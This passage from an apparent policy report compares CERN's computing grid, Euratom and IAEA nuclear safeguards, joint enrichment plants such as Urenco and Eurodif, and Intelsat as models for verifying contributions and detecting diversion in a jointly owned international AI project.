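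The sites promise this capacity in a memorandum of understanding that is not legally binding. Unlike the coal and steel treaty, it provides for no fines, so the grid relies on members knowing who has promised what. WLCG's *Sample MoU* refers readers to a single list of every centre's pledges.

### One year of requests and pledges

In early 2026, for example, each experiment described its past use of the grid, its current plans and the capacity it would need in 2027. The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group then examined the requests. Most of its members come from the countries that pay for the grid. In 2023, it had nine members from Europe and North America and two from CERN, one of whom served as secretary (Allton, Christakoglou et al., 2023).

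The reviewers send the experiments written questions, meet their computing staff and show them a draft to check for factual errors. The experiments received the draft on 26 March 2026. ATLAS and LHCb were satisfied, but CMS and ALICE argued with the reviewers over cuts on the order of ten petabytes, mostly to disk space, according to the minutes of the WLCG management board. If the requests exceed the capacity on offer, CERN's scientific committee for the LHC experiments can make the experiments scale down their requests or set priorities.

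The funding agencies then discuss the recommendations at the Computing Resources Review Board, which meets every April and October. A senior CERN manager chairs the board, which is a weakness because CERN runs the largest site in the grid under review. But the money belongs to the agencies, and they decide what to pledge. Their deadline for 2027 pledges was 14 September 2026, according to WLCG (2026).

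Sites then buy and install the machines. The American part of ALICE submits a yearly plan with budgets and milestones to the US Department of Energy, as Chakaberia explained in *ALICE-USA Computing Project Status Report* (2026). For 2026, the group planned to buy processors and storage by the end of March, install them by the end of June, and file its 2027 pledges by the end of September.

ALICE-USA (2026) reported that it had a good plan for the year until a "Budget and AI price disaster" struck. The price increases caused concern across the whole grid that spring, although its managers thought it too early to recalculate what the experiments needed. Pledging capacity instead of money protects the scientists when prices rise, but the contributor must then pay more or deliver less. An AI pool that relied on contributions of chips would have the same problem, and a state that delivered late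 could blame the market whether or not that was the real reason.

The experiments' computing needs can also differ from the plan. According to CERN (2024), the agencies' pledges for 2023 were approved in March 2022, when nobody knew exactly how the accelerator would run. The season was then shortened, and three of the experiments got fewer proton collisions than they expected. But ALICE recorded more data in one run with lead nuclei than in the LHC's entire previous running period. Members of a research pool have to expect large departures from the plan, so a departure is weaker evidence of diversion.

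### Measuring the work

An hour on a new processor gets more done than an hour on an old one, so the grid needs a unit that takes speed into account. For years it used HEP-SPEC06 (HS06), a set of test programs that gives each machine a speed score. Multiplying the score by the time that a job occupies the machine gives the amount of work:

work = number of cores × score per core × time

A job that uses eight cores for ten hours, with an HS06 score of 10 per core, counts as 800 HS06-hours. An HS06-year is 8,760 HS06-hours, the work a processor with a score of 1 can do in a year. In 2023 the grid began moving to a new test, HEPScore23, which uses the experiments' own software and was initially matched to the HS06 scale. Both tests were designed for ordinary processors, so an AI pool would need its own test.

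Sinervo (2024), who chaired the scrutiny group, reported that the grid did 13.9 million HS06-years of work in 2023, equivalent to about 1.5 million cores running continuously. CERN's own site supplied about a fifth of the total, or 2.8 million HS06-years. At about 9.3 HS06 per core, that is the work of about 300,000 cores.

| Part of the grid in 2023 | Share of the work | HS06-years | Equivalent cores |
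|---|---|---|---|
| Tier-0 (CERN) | 20% | 2.8 million | 300,000 |
| Tier-1 centres | 30% | 4.2 million | 450,000 |
| Tier-2 centres | 50% | 7.0 million | 750,000 |

The reviewers need the same measure for each site to compare what it delivered with what it pledged. Suppose a site pledges a capacity of 100,000 HS06 and its accounts for the year record 92,000 HS06-years of use. The experiments have then used 92% of what it promised. The 8% shortfall may mean that machines were broken or busy with other work, or that the experiments did not send enough jobs.

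The published totals alone are too coarse for a member to find out whether 100,000 cores had spent the year on something else. For 2022, Sinervo (2023) gave 12.6 million HS06-years and about 1.2 million cores. Taken literally, the figures show that the work grew by 10% in 2023 while the number of cores grew by 25%, which would mean the average core became slower. That is unlikely when sites keep buying newer machines, and rounding probably explains most of the discrepancy.

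### What the accounts reveal

The accounts do show which experiments benefit. ALICE was the heaviest user of CERN's own machines in 2022, and CMS was in 2023. This matters to funding agencies because many support only some of the experiments. Contributors also get public credit. NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier 1 facility Annual report 2025* counts 437 papers by ALICE and ATLAS that year, all acknowledging the Nordic centre's help.

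Large failures are easy to see without an audit because the experiments depend on the sites. In November 2017 a burst water main flooded the Italian Tier-1 centre in Bologna. Lucchesi (2018) reported to the review board that about 18% of LHCb's data was inaccessible for many weeks.

In most years the grid has had a surplus of computing power. All four experiments used much more processing in 2022 and 2023 than the sites had pledged, because sites let them run jobs on machines that would otherwise have stood idle. The grid's accounts record how much work each site has pledged and how much it reports, but not how much its machines could have done, so they do not work like a nuclear material balance. Many of these centres also serve other sciences, and nobody asks them to explain how the remaining hours were used.

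Members of the grid care whether a site delivers its share of computing time, and what else the site does hardly matters to them. A joint AI project that banned certain uses would also have to account for the computing time each site spends on other work. The grid is therefore a precedent only for verifying contributions, which is the easiest part of a pooling agreement to verify.

Even the reports of delivered work depend heavily on the sites. Their software records the jobs and sends the totals to a central system, and the sites' own administrators then check the figures by hand, as Paparrigopoulos described in *Follow up on the WLCG review of accounting and pledge management tools*. The grid's operations team surveyed the sites in June 2023, and 23 replied. Most were satisfied with the quality of the data, though about one in ten rated it poor.

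The experiments could provide an independent check on the sites' figures, because they know which jobs they sent and how long these ran. The team began importing their records to make the comparison. But ALICE supplied no data, LHCb supplied running times without the amount of work, and the CMS figures showed a big discrepancy that the team had yet to explain. Nearly twenty years after members set up the grid, Paparrigopoulos considered the data reliable for only one of the four experiments, ATLAS.

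There is no sign that anyone cheated. A site that exaggerated its work would gain only a slightly better reputation. The coal and steel officials who relied on scrap dealers' documents had the same weakness in their system, but the dealers stood to gain a subsidy. The grid's accounts seem good enough for a community with little reason to lie, but accounting for AI computing time among rivals would need much better evidence.

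### How CERN cut off Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN, but its scientists had worked there for decades under cooperation agreements, and its institutes had supplied parts of the detectors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and announced that it intended to let the cooperation agreement lapse. It confirmed the decision in December 2023, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024.

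Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. This depended on their employer, not their nationality, so Russians working at universities elsewhere could stay. Ukraine's supporters criticised CERN for keeping a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow. The experiment teams had to find other people to maintain Russian-built equipment, and the grid's managers had to plan without several Russian computing centres.

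Russia could not take back what it had contributed. One instrument in the CMS detector still contains brass from melted-down Russian naval shells. A full member would have had more protection, because the Council can expel a member only for breaking its obligations and only by a two-thirds vote. But the Convention does not provide for a refund to a state that leaves.

The publication rule limited what Russia lost by being excluded, since Russian physicists can still read every paper from the LHC. A state expelled from a secret AI project would lose the model unless it had already made a copy. Members who feared expulsion would therefore have a reason to copy the weights while they still had access, so the project would most need to prevent copying during a crisis between members.

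### The dispute over a "CERN for AI"

Politicians and researchers who call for a "CERN for AI" often mean different things. The think tank RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts their overlapping and competing visions into five concepts. It proposes to assess each with Porter's five forces, a business strategy model that examines a firm's rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes for its product, suppliers and customers.

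CERN would do well on such a test, because no company sells a substitute for its results and no rival has a comparable collider. A joint laboratory that tried to build the leading AI model would compete with companies for staff and chips, and members might find it cheaper to buy the companies' product. A body that gave academics computing time would face less competition. How useful the CERN analogy is therefore depends on which kind of institution its supporters want.

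Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. He points out that a small group of neighbouring European states founded CERN just after a world war, when enthusiasm for international institutions was unusually high. Its founders agreed on what it was for, whereas governments would disagree even on whether an AI institute should only test companies' models or also develop ways to make them safer. Several members closed national physics laboratories and sent the resources to CERN. He doubts governments would do the same with AI, which they regard as vital to their economies and armed forces.

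Frazier's alternative resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts review published research and summarise it for governments. This would avoid most of the problems of diversion, because there would be few pooled resources to divert. But Frazier himself argues that pooling is essential, because research on AI risks needs more data and compute than most governments can afford. A panel of reviewers could summarise only the experiments that others had enough compute to run.

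Supporters of the analogy start from that need. Chatham House argues that an international body for AI safety research would require its own technical infrastructure, possibly including data centres. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, list six reasons for CERN's success, including stable public money, independence from industry, and the concentration of talent, funding and equipment in one place. They complain that the European Commission has borrowed CERN's name for scattered supercomputers and research grants that hardly resemble it. They also welcome the way scientists take what they have learned back home. A project with secret methods would have to treat that as a leak.

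CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world* reverses Frazier's argument, holding that current geopolitical tensions make such organisations more necessary. That may be true, but it doesn't make them easier to found. CERN's treatment of Russia suggests that a scientific institution can survive a political break with a partner, though CERN did so by excluding Russia rather than by keeping the rivals together.

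Frazier seems right about any project that needs to keep its results secret. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues for merging the leading AI efforts into one project that is both highly secure and transparent. CERN has shown how to be transparent, but it has never had to protect anything as valuable as the weights of a leading model.

The supporters have a better case for open research, but CERN's computing does not support their preference for concentrating computing in a few places. The accelerator is in one place, but about 80% of the processing in 2023 took place elsewhere. That works because each collision can be analysed separately, so a hundred sites can each take a batch. Training a large AI model usually requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which is much easier in one building. *Why the Commission must think bigger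 on CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, therefore proposes about 200,000 advanced chips in no more than five places.

A grid like CERN's would suit work that researchers can divide up, such as running thousands of safety tests on a finished model. Each site would normally need a copy of the model's weights. That is fine for an open model, but if the weights are secret, someone could steal them from any university computer room on the grid.

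## Jointly owned nuclear fuel plants and nuclear safeguards

Partners in a nuclear fuel plant may have a strong reason to steal from one another, unlike CERN's members, who have little. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that splits most readily, and most power reactors need a higher share. An enrichment plant raises the share to around 3.5%, and can keep raising it until the uranium is fit for a bomb. Reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can also be used in weapons.

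Several states have shared such plants anyway, and inspectors have spent more than sixty years working out how to detect diversion from nuclear sites. Harack and colleagues rely on this record when they write that AI agreements resembling past ones on similarly sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy, are roughly as verifiable as those were. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because at the largest plants, measurements alone could miss the loss of enough plutonium for thirty bombs.

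### What Euratom owns and what its inspectors may see

The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty in 1957 to create Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns the special fissile materials covered by its inspections, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Formally, this is close to what the American consultants wanted in 1946.

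Article 87 gives states and companies an unlimited right to use and consume any material they have properly acquired. The Community records the material's value in a special account, but the holder bears any loss and keeps any gain. A power company can therefore treat its fuel much as if it owned it. The inspections don't depend on the Community's title either, since they also cover ores and natural uranium, which the Community doesn't own. Common ownership of this kind would do little to help the members of an AI pool detect diversion, because registering every member's chips in the name of a joint institution would not show how the chips were being used.

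The European Commission recruits the inspectors, and the Euratom Treaty gives them access "at all times" to the places, records and people they need to see. A government may send its own officials along, provided they don't delay the inspection. If someone refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and get the president's approval afterwards.

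The penalties range from a warning to the removal of a company's nuclear material. In between, the Commission can put a company under outside management for up to four months, as it did with a German fuel manufacturer in 1990 for breaking the accounting rules. The High Authority for coal and steel could fine firms, but it could not take over their management.

But Euratom defines diversion unusually narrowly. Under Article 77, the Commission must make sure that materials are not diverted from the uses their holders have declared. The article does not prohibit weapons, and France developed and tested its bomb while a member. Article 84 also exempts material being processed for defence or already in a military establishment. Inspectors can therefore check whether a company is using material as it declared, but they do not judge whether other members would approve of that use. States that disagree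 about military AI could agree to a similar rule, though it would protect them only against undeclared uses.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate organisation linked to the United Nations. Euratom's members wanted to keep their own inspectors, but the Soviet Union and other countries outside Euratom complained that this would amount to self-inspection. Under a 1973 compromise, Euratom continued its inspections and the IAEA gained the right to check the results independently. A joint AI project could face the same complaint, because outsiders have little reason to accept the members' assurances about one another.

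The Commission replaced its 2005 regulation in July 2025, after an evaluation found that the old rules worked but had gradually become less effective as technology changed. According to the European Commission (2025), the new rules provide for "safeguards by design" at certain complex installations, so that builders consider inspection before construction starts. The 1946 consultants had a similar idea. AI hardware changes much faster than nuclear plants do, so a pool that revised its inspection rules every twenty years would be checking for the wrong things most of the time.

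### How the IAEA builds up its evidence

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, aim for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities", in the words of a model agreement from the early 1970s quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, allowing for unavoidable losses in making it. For plutonium it is 8 kg.

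The meaning of "timely" depends on how much more work the material needs before it could go into a weapon. The physicist Edwin Lyman set out the goals as follows in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
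| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA may allow itself longer in countries that have accepted wider inspections and where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

A plant's operator first declares all its nuclear material, listing the type, amount, form and exact location of each item. Inspectors count the items, weigh some and send samples to a laboratory. They seal containers so that they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened one, and they install cameras over storage ponds and doorways. With seals and cameras in place, inspectors do not have to measure everything again, because a drum that nobody has touched should still hold the same material.

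Enrichment plants need a more delicate approach. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005) explains that owners don't want outsiders to look closely at their centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA doesn't much want its inspectors to learn how the machines work either. Inspectors therefore visit the centrifuge halls at short notice, make limited observations and take samples from surfaces. Tiny particles of uranium, which are hard for an operator to clean up completely, can show whether the plant has enriched beyond its declared level without revealing how the centrifuges work. This eases the tradeoff between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

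Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state opens more of its nuclear activities to inspection. As the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* explains, the protocol allows short-notice access to suspect sites and gives inspectors more authority to look for undeclared work.

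In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Christina Krawec divides the resulting evidence into three streams: what states supply, what inspectors collect, and what comes from news reports, scientific papers, trade data and information that governments volunteer about one another. Analysts compare the three and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

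### The material balance

At a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, inspectors can't simply count items. They draw up a material balance instead:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends the year with 560 kg. Then 40 kg is unaccounted for, which would be enough for five bombs.

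But every figure in the sum comes from a measurement with some error. The operator partly calculates the plutonium content of the used fuel that arrives, and some plutonium leaves in waste or sticks to the inside of the equipment. Even if no one steals any plutonium, the plant will therefore report a small loss in some years and a small gain in others. The inspectors have to decide how large a loss should make them suspect theft.

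Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the capacity of the one Japan is building at Rokkasho. If the measurement error is 1%, the standard deviation of the annual balance is 80 kg. Even if nothing has been diverted, the plant will show an apparent loss of 40 kg or more in about three years out of ten, so the apparent loss of five bombs' worth of plutonium in the example above is not evidence of diversion.

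Inspectors want few false alarms. If they accept a 5% chance of suspecting an honest plant, they should raise the alarm only when the apparent loss exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. (This assumes the errors follow the usual bell curve.) To be 95% sure that a real theft will set off the alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

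That is about 33 significant quantities. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the same formula to Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. Someone who stole 8 kg from the hypothetical plant would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing, so the balance is practically useless against a theft of that size.

Better instruments would help, but to detect the loss of 8 kg in a yearly balance, the error would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03%. Drawing up the balance more often looks more promising, because less plutonium passes through the plant between balances.

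| Balance | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

These figures make short periods look better than they are. They leave out the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the time, which doesn't shrink with the period, and a full stocktaking usually means stopping work. A thief can also take a little each month. If the same instrument errs in the same direction every time, the monthly errors add up over the year, and the shorter periods don't help inspectors detect the loss.

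### Missing plutonium in practice

Lyman collected cases in which plants could not account for their plutonium. The best documented case was at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, which opened in 1988. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. Most of it was probably dust inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the material. But the device for measuring this dust had an error of about 15%, so even if it showed all 69 kg, 8 kg could have gone missing. The IAEA wanted the company to cut the boxes open. The company refused until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the dispute public. The company then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

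There is no evidence that anybody stole plutonium from Tokai, but a check meant to detect a theft within a month took years to rule one out. Lyman blames the IAEA's reluctance to treat unexplained discrepancies as violations. That reluctance could help a real thief, but it is easy to understand, because with a 5% false-alarm rate, twenty plants where nothing was stolen would produce one false accusation a year on average.

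Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, had an accounting system that was supposed to be much faster. In 2001 staff from Euratom and BNFL, the company that ran the plant, described it as a fully operational form of near-real-time accounting. In 2005 staff discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for eight months. The spilled liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. It had stayed inside the building, but a thief could presumably have removed plutonium at the same rate without being noticed any sooner.

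Material accounting gave the first warning of the leak. Several of the plant's safety instruments were out of order, but the safeguards department noticed that the plant had measured less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained. A material balance is very slow, but it can reveal a problem nobody was looking for, which a camera pointed at a door can't do.

### Why inspectors can't rely on the balance

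Seals, cameras and visits have to detect the losses the accounts would miss. A thief needs to get the plutonium out of the building as well as hide the shortage in the records. That means breaking a seal, passing a camera or a radiation detector, or using a route the operator failed to declare. Inspectors verify the design of a plant because an undeclared pipe could bypass all the instruments.

These measures provide most of the assurance at a large plant. Suppose cameras and seals have a 90% chance of exposing someone who removes 8 kg from the plant in the example. Adding the material balance, which has a 6% chance, raises the total to only 90.6% if the two work independently. However, anyone can check the calculation behind the 6%, but the 90% depends on guesses about how clever the thief is and whether the camera was working. The IAEA can therefore tell its members fairly precisely how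 poorly its material accounting detects a removal, but it has no equally solid figure for the measures that compensate for this weakness.

Safeguards also depend on access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify the material there. In January 2026 it wrote to Tehran that it could not rule out diversion of declared material unless Iran supplied reports on the affected sites and let inspectors verify them. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections impossible to justify legally, according to the IAEA (2026). Even an accurate inventory goes out of date within weeks once inspectors can't return. Inspectors can report that they have lost track of the material, which is useful to other governments but isn't evidence of diversion.

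### Two ways to share an enrichment plant

Joint ownership might put foreign colleagues in a plant every day, while inspectors only visit. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked the expert group to study joint fuel plants. The group had two working examples, both set up in Europe in the 1970s.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed Urenco to develop centrifuges together. A committee of the three governments decides on security, customers and transfers of technology, and the company runs the business. Since 1993 the company has concentrated plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A partner that left could keep operating the plant on its territory, but it would struggle to build new centrifuges without the others. This division of work gives each partner some protection against a seizure by another, a form of protection that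 the 1946 consultants did not consider.

Eurodif had five members (France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran) but only one plant, in France. The other four members paid for shares of its output. Only France operated the plant and knew how its crucial parts worked.

The expert group thought a multinational staff would make diversion less likely. The IAEA published the group's view that a joint plant puts all the partners "under a greater degree of scrutiny from peers and partners". Employees of several nationalities would have to conspire to hide a theft, and the group stated explicitly that its argument held only if they did not collude. It even suggested that the IAEA might inspect such plants less. A few large joint plants would also leave fewer places to watch.

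This is the closest nuclear experts have come to endorsing the Oxford argument about pooling, but the group argued mainly from common sense. It acknowledged that earlier studies had reached no specific conclusions about how joint enrichment plants affected the spread of weapons, and it did not compare theft or cheating at joint and national plants. Urenco's good record with its uranium is also hard to interpret, because its three owners were allies and at least two of them did not want to build a bomb.

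The group also saw that the access that lets partners monitor each other also lets them learn sensitive technology. The more access they have, the more likely the technology is to reach people who should not have it. A joint plant could also provide cover for a secret one nearby, because it would explain why a country was buying certain parts and training certain engineers. The group therefore preferred the Urenco model for partners that already had the technology and the Eurodif model for those that did not.

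This caution made Eurodif's other shareholders less independent. When the French plant needed new technology, they could vote on the general decision but had no access to the detailed assessment of the technical risks, so they had to trust the French shareholder. The scrutiny for which the group praised joint plants was therefore weakest in the model that best protected know-how.

### A. Q. Khan and the limits of material accounts

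By then the group had an example of how information could leak under Urenco's model. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo, helping to translate German documents on centrifuges into Dutch.

A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan's interest in the machines and reported him. The Dutch authorities moved Khan to a less sensitive job in October 1975 but did not arrest him. That December he went on leave to Pakistan and never returned to work. He had copied designs and knew which European companies supplied the parts, which was perhaps just as useful. He then led Pakistan's enrichment programme, which produced the uranium for bombs. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

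Urenco's uranium accounts could not have revealed Khan's theft, because he took drawings and what he had learned, and no uranium was missing. The opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock would have balanced as well after he left as before. Extra seals on the uranium would have made no difference. Material accounting relies on the fact that a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places at once, whereas a design or a file of model weights can be copied while the original stays in place.

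Joint ownership was only partly to blame. Pakistan was not a partner in Urenco, and Khan worked for a private subcontractor and had passed a careless security check. A purely Dutch programme could have made the same mistake. But the partners had agreed to share their work, so Almelo had German centrifuge documents that needed translating, and this gave one badly vetted employee access to more information.

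Scrutiny by colleagues also worked better than the outcome suggests. Veerman noticed what Khan was doing and reported it long before Pakistan had a working plant, but the Dutch failed to act decisively. Ruud Lubbers, a minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone so that the agency could follow his activities. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

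Since that exposure, Urenco's owners have found a way to allow plants with its centrifuges in other countries without giving those countries access to the sensitive technology. They have signed agreements with the United States and France to protect it. This arrangement resembles letting a customer use an AI model through the internet without sharing the weights. It also makes the customer dependent on the supplier, as in the Eurodif model, because the customer can't repair or replace technology it doesn't understand.

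### When a member is denied its share

A state that joins a pool may worry more about whether it will receive what it has paid for than about theft by other members. Iran bought into Eurodif in the mid-1970s, when the shah was planning many reactors. It lent France $1 billion for the project and acquired a right to about a tenth of the enriched uranium the plant would produce.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the reactors and stopped its payments. According to the expert group, Iran, like Italy, had agreed to take and pay for more uranium than it could use, and it got back most of its original investment. This account is correct but incomplete. Iran later revived its nuclear programme and asked for the uranium, but France refused, saying the contract had lapsed. They argued until a 1991 settlement, in which France repaid the loan with interest. Iran remained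 an indirect shareholder but never received any enriched uranium.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since to explain why their country must enrich its own uranium. They have an interest in making this argument, and Iran kept its enrichment plants secret for years, which a state worried only about fuel supplies had little need to do. But the complaint is serious, because Iran owned part of a plant and still had no way to get fuel when the host government didn't want to deliver it. Members of an AI pool would be in the same position if one government controlled the site and could suspend their accounts. Each would have a good reason to keep a national programme going in case this happened, which would defeat much of the purpose of pooling.

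The expert group suggested a reserve from which countries could buy fuel if their supplier failed to deliver for political reasons. The IAEA later created one in Kazakhstan. Its board approved the plan in 2010, and the first uranium arrived at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen in October 2019. The reserve holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. Donors covered the cost of around $150 million. The first $50 million came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett.

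A country can apply for uranium if its supply has broken down, it can't buy fuel on the market, and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about diversion there. The country pays the market price. The IAEA owns the uranium, so Kazakhstan has no right to decide who gets it, though it could physically stop it from leaving, as any host could. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also arranged transit through Russia and China in advance.

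The expert group had already identified the weakness in this kind of guarantee. The IAEA's board would have to approve any decision, so a country that distrusted one supplier would now have to persuade a board of 35 governments. The group asked what legitimate reasons the board could have for refusing and whether a country could appeal. No country bought from the bank in its first five years. This may mean that the market worked well or that the bank deterred suppliers from breaking contracts, but it doesn't show whether the board would sell to an unpopular member in a crisis.

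An AI institution couldn't easily copy the fuel bank. Reactor fuel is largely interchangeable and keeps for decades, whereas unused computing time is lost and chips lose their value within a few years. The closest substitute might be computing capacity reserved at a second site under a different government.

### Does technical help spread weapons?

The IAEA also shares knowledge deliberately, through a technical cooperation programme that provides members with equipment, training and expert advice, mostly for uses such as medicine, farming and reactor safety. It offers this help partly in exchange for their accepting safeguards. This is a form of pooling, since members pay into a common fund and draw on one another's expertise.

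In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined whether the programme also helps states towards a bomb. Their statistical analysis of assistance between the early 1970s and 2001 found that states that received more help with projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to begin pursuing nuclear weapons, after allowing for other influences such as security threats. They suggested that this help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed because it trains people in skills that a bomb project also needs.

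A government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so its interest in weapons may have led to the assistance instead of the other way round. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because governments don't announce when they first become interested in a bomb. Very few countries have ever started a weapons programme, so a handful of cases can also have a large effect on the result.

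The wider research is divided. Matthew Fuhrmann reported a similar link in 2009 for civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries. Matthew Kroenig replied that the danger comes from sensitive help, such as with enrichment or reprocessing, and much less from ordinary civilian cooperation. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes make the technology easier to get but also attract foreign attention and give other governments leverage, such as the threat of cutting off fuel.

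These findings conflict less than they appear to. Miller studied power programmes as a whole, while Brown and Kaplow studied one type of assistance, and a country can have either without the other. Together, the findings suggest that the kind of help matters more than the amount. The same seems plausible for AI. A joint project that teaches visiting engineers to run hospital software is unlikely to alarm anyone, but one that teaches them to train a leading model from scratch may produce competitors, even if members carefully track the project's chips.

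### Which IAEA tools would work for AI

Many writers have rejected an "IAEA for AI" on the grounds that AI differs too much from nuclear energy. Krawec instead examines 24 of the agency's verification tools, asking whether each has an equivalent for AI, how hard it would be to build, who would have to agree and how soon it could start. She rates three of the tools as follows.

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
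|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers and other open sources | A public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what treaties require | Developers publish more about their computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of the chips, memory and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

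The database comes first because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. But it would reveal the least about a dishonest member, since the IAEA uses open sources mainly to check what states and inspectors have told it. Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete. The hardware list ranks last because no organisation has the power to demand one from AI companies.

The tool that Krawec considers least practical for regulating the industry could be among the first that a joint data centre uses. A joint institution that owns its machines can list them without passing a law, and it can let members inspect the building to check the list. It could share the list with members but keep it from thieves by treating it as confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

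Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium in one respect, because chips don't turn into dust or stick to the inside of pipes. But a count proves less about whether the chips have been misused. An inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium in its sealed container knows that nobody has put it in a bomb, whereas a chip found in its rack may have been used for a forbidden job the night before. Members would therefore need to account for computing time as well as chips.

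Krawec also proposes more research on whether the technical cooperation programme has an equivalent for AI, which would reward states that follow the rules with access to technology and training. Such a programme could persuade countries with few chips to accept inspections. Brown and Kaplow's findings are a reason to decide which skills to leave out before offering any training.

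## Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite system

Eurodif's shareholders had to trust France because only France ran the plant and knew how it worked. Intelsat, the organisation behind the first worldwide system of communications satellites, began with a similar imbalance. Its members owned the satellites jointly from 1964, but one of them, an American company called Comsat, designed, bought and operated them for the others. It took the members fifteen years to bring management fully under their own control.

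### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite system alone. It led the world in satellite technology and was the only Western country with rockets to launch satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that the US government still chose to share the system, mainly to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and gain influence in developing countries. It also wanted to forestall a system planned by AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T's satellites would have used lower orbits, needed expensive ground stations and mostly served rich countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

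Congress created Comsat in 1962 as a private company. Telephone companies and other carriers held half its shares, and the public held the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. A law review article, *International Satellite Communications and the Law*, describes Comsat as the dominant participant in the negotiations that followed. European governments considered a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. In August 1964 they signed interim agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, on the understanding that all the parties would renegotiate the terms later.

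Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. The system reached all the continents in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and had 109 member countries by 1983. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business, and the members privatised it in 2001.

### How use set shares, payments and votes

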